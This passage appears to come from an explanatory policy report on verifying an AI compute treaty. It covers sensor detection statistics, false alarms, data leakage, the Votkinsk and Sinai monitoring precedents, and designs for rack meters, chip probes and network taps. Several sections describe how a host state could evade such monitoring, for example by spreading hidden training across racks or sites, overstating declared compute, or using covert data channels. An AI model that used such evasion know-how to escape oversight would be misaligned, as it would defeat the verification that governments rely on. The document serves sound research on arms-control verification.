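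The monitoring state can catch more violations by averaging the readings and deciding once than by judging each day separately. Suppose a violation raises each day's reading by 0.3 standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, one day's reading would catch only 9 per cent of violations. The average of 60 readings varies √60 times less than a single reading, so the same rise equals 0.3 × √60, or about 2.3, standard deviations of the average. By the detection formula used earlier, the average would catch 75 per cent of violations, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for the whole 60 days. Judging each day separately, with a threshold high enough to keep false alarms at 5 per cent over the same period, would catch only 13 per cent.

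Repeated readings can make up for a sensor's lack of precision, but only slowly, because the separation grows with the square root of the number of readings. A sensor with a daily separation of 0.3 needs 100 days to match one reading from a sensor with a separation of 3. That may be fast enough to detect an AI training run that lasts several months, but not a nuclear explosion.

A violator can also work intermittently. If it spreads 60 days of forbidden activity over 240 days, the average shift falls to a quarter of its size, while the longer record only halves the scatter of the average. The separation drops to about 1.2 and the detection rate to 31 per cent. But the violator has to wait four times as long for its result, which might count as a success if the treaty is meant to slow down a rival.

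### Errors that repeat

Averaging reduces only the errors that change from day to day. A sensor may also have a fixed error, perhaps from poor installation or unusual equipment in the building. The table compares a sensor with only daily scatter to one that also has a fixed error, whose standard deviation equals the shift that a violation would cause. The false-alarm rate is 5 per cent over the whole period.

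| Days of readings | Detection with daily scatter only | Detection with a fixed error as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 24% | 17% |
| 30 | 50% | 21% |
| 60 | 75% | 23% |
| 120 | 95% | 25% |

With the fixed error, detection never exceeds 26 per cent, however long the sensor runs. A more precise instrument with the same fixed error would reach the same ceiling sooner. The monitoring state can remove the error by calibrating the sensor at each site or by comparing a site's readings with its earlier ones, but the comparison fails if the host was already cheating when the record began.

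A violation in a blind spot does not shift the reading, so even after 600 days the monitoring state raises an alarm on only 5 per cent of such violations, the same rate as for compliant hosts.

Disguised AI training may be a similar case. The chip counters described earlier caught only about 43 per cent of it in the hardest test. If each 30-second window had an independent 43 per cent chance of catching it, five minutes of readings would catch it more than 99 per cent of the time. But the figure could also be an average across disguises that nearly always fail and others that nearly always work. An operator who had found one that works could then use it for months.

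### False alarms among 100,000 chips

The same counters had a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent. If a monitoring state checked 100,000 chips, none of which was being used for training, it would get about 3,060 false flags every 30-second round. Continuous checking would produce almost nine million a day.

A sensible monitor would act only on chips that the classifier flags several rounds in a row. If errors were independent between rounds, only about three of the 100,000 compliant chips would be flagged three times in a row, while the classifier would still flag 97 per cent of the chips that were training. But a permitted program that resembles training in one round will probably resemble it in the next. In the worst case, the classifier would flag the same 3,060 compliant chips every time, and the extra rounds would not reduce the number of false alarms.

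The monitor could also look for clusters of flags, because a large training run needs many chips in one place. A site with 1,000 chips would raise about 31 flags in a round if it were compliant, and about 126 if 100 of its chips were secretly training. Repeated errors could make this check unreliable too, because a compliant site that ran one misleading program on every chip could raise 1,000 flags at once. A monitoring state would therefore need to measure how errors repeat over time and across chips, which it could do on compliant chips before a treaty began.

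### Leakage adds up as well

Averaging repeated readings makes it easier to detect secrets as well as violations, and to the same degree, so a limit that protects a host against one reading may not protect it against many. In the earlier example of the missile gauge, an error of 60 cm let an observer guess the secret version correctly 53 per cent of the time. If the same canister passed the gauge 60 times, averaging the readings would reduce the error to 7.7 cm. The chance of a correct guess would rise to 74 per cent, above the 70 per cent that the host would accept.

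A secret that changes can leak even more in total. Suppose each reading also picks up a hidden quantity with a separation of 0.3. One reading leaks only 0.06 bits about it, by the formula given earlier. Sixty readings leak 1.3 bits if the quantity stays the same, but 3.7 bits if it takes a new value every day, because each reading then reveals something new.

A coarse sensor that runs all the time suits a host that only needs to hide brief events. A daily total of electricity use, for example, would show a two-month training run but not what happened in any particular ten minutes. Constant monitoring works poorly for a host that wants to hide a routine. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* gives the example of an observer who used to see vehicles at a military base occasionally and, with more frequent images, learns that they tend to arrive every Monday. The article treats being able to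 turn a sensor off as one form of control, because the parties can then agree on how often it measures.

### What phone records reveal

Mobile-phone records show that people's routines can be distinctive even when recorded coarsely. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of records from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position only by the hour and to the precision of the network's antennas. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people. An observer might get such points from social-media posts or from seeing someone make a call, and could then follow that person through the rest of the records.

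Making the data coarser helped very little, because the share of people who could be singled out from the records fell only roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. By that rule, about 75 per cent of people could still be singled out from data ten times as coarse. Halving the share would require data about a thousand times as coarse, if the rule held that far.

*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimates that four location points would single out 93 per cent of a population of 60 million. The paper tested critics' argument that people seem unique only because the data sets are small. One critic had estimated that four points would single out just 1 per cent of people in a set of about 20 million. The 93 per cent estimate relies on a statistical model and three months of records from a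 million people. A more cautious calculation gave a lower bound of only 22 per cent for four points, but 87 per cent for five.

The share of people who can be singled out also depends on the place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of people in Shenzhen, in southern China.

These studies measured how distinctive the records were, not how many people anyone had identified. There are also far fewer data centres than phone users, and their owners are often known. The results are most relevant to a treaty that published chip readings without the operators' names. An analyst who knew the release dates of a few AI models might match them to bursts of activity and identify the operators. Taking the readings less often would probably not prevent this.

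### What electricity meters reveal

Household electricity meters are closer to the sensors that an AI treaty might use. In *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles*, Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues (2026) used a year of 15-minute readings from 1,208 homes in Upper Austria. They summed the readings over longer and longer intervals, up to a full week. For each interval length, they trained software to infer eight facts about a household from one week of data, such as whether it had a sauna or owned its home. They scored the software on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 1 means no mistakes.

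The score for recognising households with more than two residents was 0.57 with 15-minute readings and 0.54 with hourly ones. Scores for recognising large homes, apartments and homes with heat pumps fell from about 0.65 with 15-minute readings to roughly 0.36 with the coarsest data. There are 672 readings in a week of 15-minute data. The coarsest data had several hundred times fewer, but the software kept more than half of its advantage over guessing.

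Accuracy barely changed as the interval between readings grew from 15 minutes to an hour, fell between a few hours and a day, and then stayed about the same up to a week. A household that insisted on hourly instead of 15-minute readings would therefore gain almost no privacy. A host state could make the same mistake with a treaty sensor by bargaining hard for a longer interval within a range where the interval makes little difference.

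Coarse readings hide some household details much better than others. The software could judge the size of a home even from coarse data, because a large home uses more electricity week after week, but it needed more frequent readings to recognise a swimming pool. Brief events are the easiest to hide. In *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (2023), the score for detecting household appliances fell by almost 0.1 on average when the interval between readings grew from one minute to 30. For kettles, which run for only a few minutes, it fell by 0.2.

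Radovanovic and colleagues assumed that a snooper would have only one week of data. A treaty sensor would collect many more weeks, so their scores may understate what such a sensor could reveal about a feature that doesn't change.

### A permanent watch at the factory gate

Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors watched the gate of the missile plant at Votkinsk around the clock, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years, until 2001. The inspectors could check what came out of the gate without seeing how the host made its missiles.

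An inspector who visited on ten random days a year would have had a 3 per cent chance of being there when a banned missile left. Constant monitoring solved that problem, but inspectors still could not tell what a closed canister held, so the Americans added the X-ray scanner. They did not regard constant monitoring as a replacement for a sharper sensor.

Both governments kept the arrangement for so long that it is good evidence a host can tolerate a permanent foreign presence with a narrow view. The inspectors' records are weak evidence about detection probability, though, because they would look much the same if neither side had ever tried to smuggle out a missile.

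### Ground sensors in the Sinai

Egypt and Israel fought over the Sinai peninsula in 1967 and 1973. A large army's main route across it ran through two mountain passes, Giddi and Mitla. In September 1975 Israel agreed to withdraw from the passes if someone reliable watched them. *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, an official American account, explains that Israel did not want to depend on the United Nations, which had withdrawn its observers in 1967 at Egypt's request. Israel asked for an American warning system instead, and Egypt agreed.

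The Americans placed four fields of unattended sensors at the approaches to the passes, with three staffed watch stations overlooking them. Different sensors responded to vibration, sound, magnetic objects, pressure on the ground and heat. None could identify a vehicle in detail. When one reacted, an operator looked for the cause with optical or night-vision equipment. The Americans reported apparent violations but did not enforce the agreement. United Nations troops patrolled the zone, and a joint commission of Egyptians and Israelis dealt with disputes.

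In *Sensors in the Sinai*, Vannoni (1998) reports an average of 200 sensor activations a day, caused by permitted activity and natural disturbances. An American official told a reporter in 1976 that the sensors picked up camels' footsteps (Torgerson, *Camels not deterred by surveillance*).

Between February 1976 and January 1980, the Americans reported 90 violations. They attributed 67 to Israel and two to Egypt, while 19 involved unidentified aircraft and two involved unidentified people. All were fairly minor, and the commission resolved them. The sensors must have reacted about 287,000 times in that period, so only about one activation in 3,200 corresponded to a reported violation. The system, which cost $92.7 million, was useful only because people checked the activations before anyone made an accusation.

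Vannoni, who worked at an American government laboratory's centre for this kind of monitoring, says the confidence the monitoring created was a major contributor to the 1979 peace treaty. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from that of the two governments' growing interest in peace. No army tried to get through the passes, so the record doesn't show how well the sensors would have worked against a serious attempt at deception.

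The Sinai was also an easy place to use coarse sensors. A column of tanks is hard to mistake for anything permitted in a demilitarised zone, and an almost empty desert contains few secrets. An AI data centre has neither advantage, because permitted and forbidden work run on the same chips and much of that work is secret.

### The 2026 dispute over AI monitoring

Researchers disagree about whether coarse readings would be enough for an AI treaty. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI-safety organisation, expects that aggregate figures, such as the total FLOP used to train a model or the share of computing used for training, will not stop a state from developing or using AI in secret.

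Cankaya considers a treaty that would allow only approved models and forbid some uses, such as fraud and covert influence campaigns. In the working paper's hardest case, a state secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose. A power sensor would register only ordinary inference, so it would not detect the violation however long it ran.

Cankaya therefore wants evidence of each workload, down to a single forward pass. Taps on the network cables would record what enters and leaves the computers. The host would keep the recordings, while the monitoring state would receive only hashes. A hash is a short code that doesn't reveal the data it was computed from, but no longer matches if anyone changes that data. The monitoring state could later choose recordings at random, and the host would have to submit them to an isolated computer system that releases only an agreed result.

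This would put very detailed information into monitoring equipment that the host might distrust. The working paper proposes sending the host a copy of everything a tap sends out. The host could then recompute the hashes and notice if the tap was sending anything else.

One reader who commented on the draft thought evidence of each workload was a reasonable long-term aim but too ambitious for now. This reader preferred telemetry, the routine measurements that cloud companies already collect. Software would use it to classify work as training, inference or possible training. A classification of possible training would lead to an inspection, much as an operator in the Sinai picked up binoculars when a sensor was activated.

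Supporters of telemetry can answer the point about forbidden uses by proposing a simpler treaty that limits the size of training runs, since enforcing it would not require anyone to know what a finished model is used for. They can also point out that the counters already exist. Cankaya believes off-the-shelf parts would be enough for the taps and hopes to keep the cost below 10 per cent of the monitored hardware's, but the complete system is still a design.

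Another reader objected to having the monitors check the samples by rerunning the work and comparing the results. Exact repetition requires all software to behave identically each time, and the reader feared that enforcing this would slow honest work so much that operators would move it to unmonitored chips. Defenders of the plan replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. If the reader is right, the two proposals may complement each other, with detailed samples for inference and telemetry for training.

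The case for telemetry still depends on how well it works against a state. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought it would probably be difficult to tell what a chip was doing from measurements such as power use if a government was trying to hide it. They thought this would be more feasible if monitors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples.

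Scher and Thiergart also describe compute accounting, in which an operator keeps a register of what its chips did. Monitors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. With telemetry alone, the remainder could be large. If 3,060 chips in every 100,000 stayed under suspicion, and each could perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. A host could exploit this by choosing permitted work that rarely causes false alarms and training on about 3,000 other chips, so that the number of flags would look normal. Readers of the draft raised a similar objection to Cankaya's plan, since the AI programs that examined the samples would also make mistakes, and monitors might learn to ignore them.

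The best defence in both cases is to investigate a random sample of the flags. Suppose that 300 of the 3,060 flagged chips were training in secret, and that inspecting a chip would always reveal this. Twenty random inspections of flagged chips would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 300. About eighteen of the twenty would expose innocent work to the inspectors. Without the telemetry, inspectors choosing at random from all 100,000 chips would have to examine about 690 to have the same chance.

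## How might limits be set for an AI compute treaty?

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about artificial intelligence but not to monitor each other's computing. At a September summit in Washington, they established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement. It describes both as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding between rivals, rather than arms control. In mid-November the incident channel was still not working and senior officials mostly contacted each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners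 sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the same month, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips.

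Sensors on AI chips exist only in proposals. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss mechanisms based on oversight, mathematical proofs and infrastructure, which they say vary in maturity and need more testing. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time. A more basic obstacle, they say, is that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, so it may lack the information that even an incident channel would need.

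### The smallest violation that matters

Negotiators could start from the smallest violation that the monitoring state needs to catch, and then ask how good the sensors must be to catch it. Suppose a treaty forbids undeclared training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and a declared data centre has 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves only 40 per cent of that in practice, partly because it has to wait for data. In 90 days the data centre performs

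100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be 3.2 per cent of the total, or the work of about 3,200 chips. To rule it out, the monitoring state has to account for all but about 3 per cent of the computing.

The share depends on the size of the data centre and the length of the period:

| Chips | Hidden run's share in 30 days | In 90 days | In 365 days |
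|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96% | 32% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

A host with 10,000 chips could hardly hide a 10²⁵ FLOP run within a month, because the run would need almost all of them. A host with a million chips could spread the run over a year and use less than a thousandth of their capacity. If the smallest violation that mattered were 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of that size would need ten times as much of the chips' capacity, and 10,000 chips could not complete it even in 90 days.

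An imperfect sensor can still slow a violator down. If the host could leave 10 per cent of the computing done by 100,000 chips unexplained without raising an alarm, the hidden run would take 29 days. With 3 per cent it would take 96 days, and with 1 per cent it would take 289 days. A monitoring state that mainly wanted to delay its rival could choose the sensor's accuracy based on the delay it needed.

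The accounts have to be more accurate than the 3 per cent figure suggests. If the estimate of unexplained computing over 90 days has a standard deviation of 3.2 per cent of the total, the hidden run would shift the estimate by one standard deviation. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the monitoring state would then catch the run only 26 per cent of the time. Catching it 90 per cent of the time would require a standard deviation of about 1.1 per cent.

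Collecting 90 days of data may also take too long. Daley points out that if monitors detect a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they provide information but no warning. If the errors are independent from day to day, monitors using the same accounts would catch the run 52 per cent of the time after 30 days and 77 per cent after 60. A more accurate sensor would make the warning both earlier and more reliable.

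A violator could also divide the run among several data centres. If ten sites of this size each hid a tenth of it, the run would be 0.3 per cent of their combined computing. Even if the sites' errors were independent and partly cancelled out, inspectors using accounts with an error of 1.1 per cent at each site would detect the run only about 24 per cent of the time. Dividing a run slows it down because the sites have to exchange data over long distances. Still, the calculation suggests that negotiators should set the required accuracy for a state's whole stock of chips.

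Sensors in a declared data centre cannot find chips in an undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, which states might pursue through whistleblowers, interviews and their intelligence agencies. About 3,200 chips in a secret building could complete the same run in 90 days. If the monitoring state could miss that many chips in a hidden building, it would gain little by making the host accept sensors able to find 300 misused chips in a declared one.

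### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues describe a form of compute accounting that combines the host's declarations with sensor readings. The monitors check some of the declared jobs, for example by rerunning parts of them on a small cluster that both sides have secured. They then add up the compute the declared jobs needed and compare it with a total estimated from sensors such as power meters.

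The jobs need checking because a host could overstate how much compute they used. If it declared a permitted run as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the run needed only 2 × 10²⁵, it could hide another run of 10²⁵ FLOP and the accounts would still balance. A host might also claim to have run the same job twice, perhaps after a failure. Baker and colleagues outline ways to handle duplicated work, but they list recognising code and data designed to fool a partial rerun as an open problem.

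The monitors could track compute in chip-hours, energy or operations. Chip-hours are the easiest to count, but a chip running a declared job may have spare capacity for hidden work. Meters measure energy directly. The treaty in this example limits operations, which no external meter counts, so the monitors would have to estimate them.

The number of operations a chip performs per joule depends on how it is used. A chip can usually perform many more operations per joule with short, less precise numbers than with long ones. Clock speed also affects the ratio, and a chip that spends most of its time fetching data from memory uses a lot of energy for little arithmetic. Suppose a chip draws 500 watts and performs 5 × 10¹³ operations a second while generating answers for users. At the same power, it might perform 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second while training at a reduced clock speed. A host that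 declared the first activity and carried out the second would hide five sixths of the operations without changing its total energy use.

Monitors can calculate the most computation that a given amount of energy allows. If a chip performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 700 watts at that speed, 10²⁵ FLOP takes at least 7 × 10¹² joules, or about 1.9 gigawatt-hours. In 90 days, 100,000 such chips drawing full power would use about 151 gigawatt-hours. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore use as little as 1.3 per cent of that energy if the violator ran its chips at maximum speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent of maximum speed, and the same power, it would use 3.2 per cent.

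The November 2026 preprint *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* derives a conservative upper limit on how much hidden computation, of any type, could have taken place given a record of power use. It also examines how much the limit improves if the monitors know something besides the power draw. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the related task of predicting how efficiently a given job could run on a given cluster and what power draw it would produce.

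### One meter or 100,000 sensors

The least intrusive arrangement would be a few meters on a building's electricity supply. Their readings would include the cooling system, which uses more power in hot weather. If cooling and other equipment add 15 per cent to the chips' consumption in winter and 25 per cent in summer, the seasonal difference is about three times the hidden run's consumption. The monitors could meter the cooling separately, but they would still have to find a few per cent of unexplained energy use among all the chips' ordinary work.

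Meters on individual racks make the search much easier without revealing much about any particular chip. If a rack holds 72 chips, the building has about 1,400 racks, and a hidden run on 3,200 chips fills about 45 racks. If the host declared those racks idle, almost all their energy would be unexplained. A violator could instead spread the work thinly over every rack, so that each again showed a discrepancy of only about 3 per cent. But it would then have to fit training around the declared jobs on thousands of machines, which would probably slow both down.

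A sensor on every chip could also measure how the current varies and perhaps detect falsely labelled training. This would require 100,000 devices inside the host's computers. If an inspector needed ten minutes to check each one, a single round would take about eight working years, compared with six weeks for the rack meters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as feasible today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

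The monitors could fit sensors to only some of the chips. If 3,200 of 100,000 chips were secretly being used for training, a random sample of 100 would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A host that could see the sensors would train on chips without them, so the monitors would have to move the sensors unpredictably and faster than the host could move its work.

Monitors could use rack meters to decide where to install more intrusive sensors. If the meters falsely flagged 1 per cent of compliant racks, about 14 racks would need a closer look in each period. Monitors would then install temporary probes on only about 1,000 of the 100,000 chips. The 1990 test-ban protocol similarly allowed more intrusive instruments only for larger explosions, although here a suspicious meter reading would trigger their use.

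### What network taps add and expose

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable, including users' questions and the model's answers. It could therefore help verify rules about which models a state uses and for what purpose. It could also expose the model's weights, which are among the host's most valuable secrets, because they cross the network when a computer loads them from storage.

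The choice of which cable to tap determines what the monitors learn and how hard the tap is to build. The links that connect a group of chips to the outside world carry text and files. The links inside the group are much faster and mostly carry intermediate numbers that mean little by themselves. For inference, Cankaya suggests tapping only the outside links of groups of a few hundred chips. Training spreads over many more chips, so the monitored group might have to be the whole cluster. Otherwise the taps would have to sample the fast internal links, which engineers have not yet shown they can do cheaply at realistic speeds.

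Cankaya's plan leaves the detailed recordings with the host, sends out only hashes and lets the monitoring state choose random samples to check. Most of the engineering guards against leaks from the tap itself. The plan omits the time of each hash, because the last digits could hide a message. The host's equipment turns the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back into light, which removes anything hidden in the light waves. A splitter then returns a copy to the tap, so that the monitoring state can check that the host has not altered the hashes. The splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can inspect under a microscope.

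The host sends the chosen samples to an isolated room in its own facility. The room contains three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the monitoring state and one by a third party. Each reruns the sampled work and checks it against the rules, and the system releases a result only if all three agree. The machine that repeats a calculation does not receive the host's claimed answer, so it cannot copy it.

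This arrangement avoids the need for a processor that both governments trust. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap based on the same principle, in which processors from parties that distrust each other check the same hashes.

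Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If 3.2 per cent of the host's records were false and a check always recognised a false record, 71 random checks would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one record in a thousand were false, the same chance would require about 2,300 checks. These numbers hardly change as the data centre grows, so checking a large site takes relatively little work for its size.

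Sampling catches false records but not hidden work that leaves no record. A violator might send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks engineers could realistically hold such channels below kilobits per second, although not to zero. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 500 years. The same channel could carry about 60 tokens of text a second, so a host could still use a hidden model inside the building for small but valuable tasks. Someone might also carry the model out on a disk, so the plan requires guards to watch everyone who enters and leaves.

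The isolated room would need much better protection, because it contains weights, training data and users' text alongside computers that belong to the monitoring state. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged computer could send one bit by returning a different answer from the others and blocking a result. The governments would therefore have to agree how many such faults to tolerate before investigating. If they allowed ten a year, a spy would need ten years to obtain the 100 bits that might describe a model's architecture.

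### Four sensors compared

| Sensor | Violation it could reveal | Secrets it could expose | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building meter | A large amount of undeclared computing | Total activity; spare capacity | Analysis of how much computing a power record can hide. Detection of disguised work in a real building is untested. |
| Rack meter | Hidden work concentrated in particular racks | Timing, size and failures of individual jobs | A smart plug on a desktop computer tracked its chip's power use. Rack meters are untested for this purpose. |
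| Current probe on a chip | Training declared as another kind of work | Probably the model's architecture | Rates of 94.6 to 97% correct for undisguised work on one chip, and lower rates for unfamiliar disguises. Leakage from the probe is untested. |
| Network tap with sampling | False declarations; unapproved models; forbidden uses | Weights and users' text if the protection fails; otherwise hashes and results | Companies sell ordinary taps, and Cankaya cites demonstrations of some other parts. The complete system is untested. |

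The evidence is strongest for the chip probe, but host states would probably object to it more than to rack meters. The meters look like the most promising starting point for a treaty that limits only large training runs, because they could locate a concentrated run and would expose less than the probe. This judgment depends on the arithmetic above and assumes that a violator could not easily spread out its work. A treaty that also restricted how states use AI models would need something like the tap.

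### A limit that both sides can test

An agreed limit has to describe measurements that inspectors can repeat. "Low resolution" would be useless, because each government could interpret it differently. For a rack meter, a treaty might set three requirements:

- The meter reports one average power reading a minute.
- A fluctuation that repeats every second reaches the recording equipment at less than a thousandth of its original strength.
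- The total energy recorded over a month is correct to within 0.5 per cent.

The host needs the rules on readings and fluctuations, and the monitoring state needs the rule on accuracy. Both sides can test the meter with signals of known strength and frequency, much as Open Skies inspectors tested cameras over painted bars. The host could also choose a few meters at random and take them apart, provided the monitoring state had supplied spares.

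The treaty would need a separate cap on the amount of data leaving the site. Suppose each of the 1,400 racks sends a 16-bit reading every minute. In 90 days the monitoring state would receive about 360 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, more than 5,000 times as much, so a cap near that amount would prevent the meters from revealing most of the weights. The readings could still contain a detailed history of the host's work.

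The cap could be much tighter if a computer at the site did the accounting and reported once a day whether the unexplained share was below the agreed limit. The monitoring state would then receive only 90 bits in 90 days, which would reveal very little about a compliant host because the answer would almost always be yes. But both governments would have to trust that computer, and the monitoring state could reanalyse the readings after a dispute only if the host had kept them. Cankaya considers stored records useful against cheating because a violator would have to guess what future software might detect. Keeping the hashed originals at the host's site would preserve this benefit without giving them to the monitoring state.

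### Trials and revision

The two governments would have to run joint trials before setting final limits, because nobody yet knows how well rack meters detect disguised training or what they leak. In each trial, one team could try to hide training among permitted jobs while another tried to extract secrets from the same meter readings. The results would give both governments a detection rate and a leakage estimate for each setting.

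Daley sees a precedent in the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty's monitoring system. That would be far too long for AI, so he proposes short cycles that could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial meetings. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend pilot programmes and public contests to break the proposed systems. Neither proposal requires a treaty, and companies could volunteer their own clusters.

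Governments would also need to revise any limit regularly. Suppose that each year better methods halve the computing needed to train a dangerous model, and the data centre doubles in size. After two years, the smallest run that could produce such a model falls from 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the data centre performs four times as much work. The hidden run's share of that work over 90 days drops from 3.2 to 0.2 per cent. A sensor that was good enough when the governments signed the treaty would then miss most violations.

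The rule for changing the limit can matter as much as the original number. Open Skies members needed consensus to make a change, so any one of them could block it. An AI treaty could instead make the limit expire every year unless both governments renewed it, but either could then escape monitoring by refusing. A safer rule might keep the old limit in force during a dispute and lower the declaration threshold on an agreed schedule. The host would then have to declare smaller runs each year, but would not automatically have to accept a sharper sensor.

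Revising the limits may not be enough if training becomes a poor guide to what AI systems can do. Daley notes that models can gain abilities by using more compute when they answer a question, without a new training run. The parties would then need to limit something else, and the sensors would have to measure it.

### Would better sensors make agreement easier?

Daley doubts that better technology alone would bring governments closer to an agreement, because it would not end the cycle in which fear of espionage limits access and the resulting doubt leads to demands for more access. Improvements in AI could even speed up this cycle, because software better at recognising hidden training may also extract more information from harmless-looking reports, giving the host another reason to withhold data. Daley concludes that a stronger monitoring system can leave less room for agreement.

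Whether the cycle gets out of control depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose the monitoring state asks for 10 more units of access, and the host responds by withholding 6 units elsewhere. If the monitoring state then asks for those 6 back, the host withholds 3.6, and so on, the demands shrink toward zero and total 25 units. If the host withholds 10 units or more in response to the first request and keeps reacting in the same proportion, the demands never stop. No one has measured such reactions, but the example suggests that governments can end the cycle without removing suspicion completely, as long as they keep each reaction smaller than the demand that caused it.

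Daley's proposals could have this effect. He wants experts to test what each channel reveals when it is queried repeatedly and when its data is combined with other data, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and give the host evidence of how the monitors handled it. He cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that it does not show a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. He expects such measures to slow the cycle without ending it.

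Other researchers are more optimistic. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. Some agreements could use existing hardware, but others would need large investments in new equipment. Baker and colleagues outline six largely independent ways to verify compliance: network taps, analog sensors, features built into chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, and think each method could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

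These findings are mostly about what engineers and institutions could build, whereas Daley is concerned with how rival governments would react to it. Baker and colleagues, though optimistic, also expect that states could get around the methods based on chips and sensors until research makes substantial progress. A government could therefore cite their assessment as a reason to reject those methods today.

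The optimists and Daley differ more clearly on whether additional methods would calm the cycle. Several independent methods could help, because a monitoring state that doubted its power meters could ask to interview engineers instead of demanding more precise meters. The interviews might expose other secrets, but not the fine detail of the chips' current. But an adversary can combine the information from all the methods, and critics could demand that each work perfectly. More methods would probably help only if the governments agreed in advance how much confidence they needed from all of them together.

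Past agreements give some support to both views. The dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections fits Daley's account, while the 1990 test-ban protocol suggests that detailed, testable rules can make a very intrusive instrument acceptable. Its negotiators could draw on results from joint experiments at both countries' test sites. AI negotiators have no comparable results yet, which makes it easier for each side to assume the worst about a sensor.

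Daley therefore wants new demands for access to be based on tested evidence. Suppose a critic argues that the host could hide a large training run by spreading it over every rack. A joint team could try this on a test cluster with the agreed meters. If the team hid 5 per cent of the cluster's computing, the monitoring state would have a strong case for better sensors. If it hid only 0.1 per cent, hiding a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a data centre of 100,000 chips would take almost eight years, and the host could reasonably refuse.
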